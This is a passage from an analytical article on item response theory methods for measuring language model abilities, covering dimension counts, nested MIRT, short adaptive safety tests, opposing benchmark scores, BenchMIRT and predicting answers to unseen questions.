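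Regression, trained separately for each unseen task, was the best predictor when all the new model's answers came from one task, and it also overtook the three-dimensional fit at 1,024 items. It has the advantage of being fitted to the particular score it predicts, while the IRT fit uses one set of abilities for all the scores. The success of that shared set across more than 100 tasks is better evidence for common dimensions than any result on a single benchmark, but it doesn't prove that those dimensions are the best description, since regression sometimes predicted better.

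### How many dimensions predicted best

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in an ordinary MIRT fit and measured the change in error on unseen tasks relative to one dimension. Two dimensions worked well when the new language model had answered few items from few tasks, but poorly as the number of items rose. Three dimensions worked poorly with a single task and reasonably well with more. Larger numbers of dimensions worked well with many tasks and many items.

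The best number of abilities to estimate therefore depended on how much data was available about the new language model, even though the models and their abilities stayed the same. Estimating three abilities from two answers adds more noise than it removes, but with hundreds of answers the fit can use finer distinctions. The researchers rightly kept the three dimensions from their factor analysis instead of switching to whichever number did best on the test data.

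They also changed the formula so that extra dimensions would do less harm in short tests:

P(correct) = σ(α(θ_g + K·θ − δ))

Here θ_g is a general ability that helps on every item, K·θ adds the effect of the other abilities, δ is the item's difficulty and α its overall discrimination. This form is called nested because removing K·θ leaves an ordinary 2PL. Fitting maximizes the log-likelihood of the whole formula plus λ times the log-likelihood of the formula without K·θ, so the general ability has to predict the answers reasonably well by itself.

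Suppose an item has α = 1 and δ = 0, and a language model has θ_g = 1 and K·θ = 0.5. The whole formula gives the model an 82% chance of success, and the general ability alone gives it 73%. If the model solves the item, both predictions count in favor of the fit. If the general ability alone had predicted 20% and the other dimensions had made up the difference, the second term would have counted against the fit.

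In adaptive tests with few tasks and items, the 2PL often beat the ordinary three-dimensional fit. The nested version closed that gap, as intended, and kept its advantage over the 2PL in longer tests. The formula includes a general ability by design, so finding one in the results is not evidence that it exists. The additional dimensions still improved predictions on unseen tasks, which is the relevant evidence about the number of abilities.

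### Short safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows that a short test can recover an overall score even when the benchmarks measure more than one ability. After OR-Bench-Hard was reversed so that a high score meant strict refusal, an adaptive test of 25 items ranked language models much as their average over all eight safety benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. As described earlier, explaining the scores on these benchmarks requires at least two abilities.

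The study also built a fixed 25-item test for each of its three factors, using the items that were most informative across the range of ability. A regression turned the results into an estimate. For comparison, the researchers drew 100 random item sets of the same size from each benchmark and applied the same regression. The table shows results for language models that were not used to select the items.

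| Factor | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting items instead of drawing them at random reduces the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but only 3% for contextual harm. The success of the three tests doesn't confirm that there are three abilities, because the researchers decided on three factors before choosing items for each. If they had divided the benchmarks into four groups, four short tests might each have predicted their own group well.

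A better test is whether items from one group can replace items from another. The study has one such result, in which a 25-item truthfulness test reproduced the ranking on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 when the same number of items was spread over all eight benchmarks. If all eight measured one ability equally well, replacing TruthfulQA items with others should have made little difference. This supports treating TruthfulQA separately, although the drop could come from its unusual scoring as well as from truthfulness.

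For single benchmarks, adaptive selection's advantage over random sampling also shrank quickly as the number of items grew. With ten items, adaptive selection estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than random sampling. With 50 items, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

### When parts of a total oppose each other

How well a short test recovers a total also depends on how the analyst defines the total. A stricter language model scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so an ordinary average cancels much of the difference between strict and lenient models. The noise in a short test easily hides the small difference that remains.

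The published correlations determine how much the three benchmark abilities cancel when averaged. If each ability has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the average is (3 + 2 × the sum of the three correlations) / 9. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.77 and −0.67, respectively, with OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scale makes both negative correlations positive. The third row assumes that a short test measures the average with an error of 0.35.

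| | OR-Bench-Hard as scored | OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the three | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation of their average | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Expected correlation of the short test with the true average | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation the study found with 25 adaptive items | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Reversing one score doubles the spread between language models without changing the noise, which accounts for most of the improvement from 0.79 to 0.96. For all eight benchmarks together, the same reversal raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. No selection algorithm in the study improved on random sampling by as much.

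The same relationship held across seven different averages. The more positively the parts correlated, the better 25 items recovered the total, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Seven overlapping combinations of eight benchmarks are a small sample, but the arithmetic is a good reason to expect the pattern elsewhere.

Reversing a score doesn't change the language models' answers or the number of abilities behind them. An analyst who took high recovery as a sign of one ability would reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on the direction of one scale. A total can be easy to recover because several distinct abilities happen to rise together, or hard because its parts cancel.

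### Predicting individual answers

BenchMIRT fits a two-dimensional model to 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks. To shorten them, Ai2 ranked the items by how well they distinguish stronger from weaker language models, while keeping a mix of easy and hard ones. Keeping 10% of the items gave nearly the same measure of reasoning or safety as the full set, and keeping 50% often came even closer.

Ten percent of the items is still about 3,400, or roughly 210 per benchmark. If a language model scores 70% on a benchmark, a random sample of 210 items estimates that score with a standard error of only 3.2 points. Ai2 gives no results for random samples of the same size, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. Ai2 also chose the items from the same benchmarks it had used to fit BenchMIRT. The pruning shortens evaluation, but it provides little evidence for two abilities beyond what the fit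 already provided.

BenchMIRT also predicted whether a language model would answer a held-out item correctly. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does equally well on every item of a benchmark. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items in the easier three quarters of a benchmark and 10% of the rest. Its overall score is 70%, so the simpler method predicts success every time and is right 70% of the time. Predicting failure on the hard items instead would be right 90% of the time. BenchMIRT was not compared with a one-ability fit to the same answers, which would also estimate item difficulties, so the gain from 70% to 79% could come entirely from those difficulties.

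The plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models by their performance on randomly held-out items. This isn't evidence against two abilities either, because the held-out items are a random part of the same benchmarks, so the average of the observed items directly estimates the quantity that determines the ranking. Two broad abilities describe why a model succeeded, but reducing its results to them can discard details that help predict its total score.

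Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried to predict answers to questions that no language model had attempted. Like JE-IRT, their method gets an item's properties from its text. Within each scenario, which is roughly one type of task, the formula is:

P(correct) = σ(α + u·φ(e))

Here e is an embedding of the question, and φ is a small neural network that turns it into a short list of demands. Each language model has its own baseline α and vector of abilities u. The method first fits u and the questions' demands to the observed answers, then trains φ to predict those demands from the questions' text. If one entry of u is the same for every language model, the matching demand makes a question easier or harder for all of them. The other entries allow different language models to do well on different questions.

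The study used HELM results for 11 scenarios, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each, and held out a fifth of the questions at a time. It calculated AUC for each question, to measure how well the method ranks language models by their chance of solving it, and for each language model, to measure how well the method ranks questions by the model's chance of solving them.

On the first measure, the multidimensional method did better than both a Rasch model that also used the text and a ranking of language models by average accuracy. Within a scenario, both simpler methods put the language models in the same order for every question, because a question's difficulty raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer for all of them. The multidimensional method can change the order from one question to the next, as a second ability would, so the comparison bears directly on the number of abilities.

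It had mixed results against a regression that gives each language model its own weights on the text embedding and doesn't assume a small number of shared abilities. Letting language models differ in how they respond to the content of a question seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show that a few common dimensions are the best way to model those differences.

Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUC values, which weakens even the first finding. Nine tenths of the questions did no better than the published figure. If only one language model misses a question, a random ranking gives an AUC anywhere from 0 to 1, and the 90th percentile across many such questions is about 0.9. A method that changes its ranking from question to question may also produce more very high and very low values, which would raise the 90th percentile without improving the average. The median would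 allow a fairer comparison.

When trained on one scenario and tested on another, the method could still rank language models on a given question in some cases, but its ranking of questions for a given model was often close to chance. A general ability would produce the first result, since a model that is strong on one task tends to be strong on others. The second result suggests that the relation between wording and difficulty is largely specific to each kind of task. That result could arise even if the language models differed in only one ability, because what makes a mathematics problem hard need not make a factual question hard.
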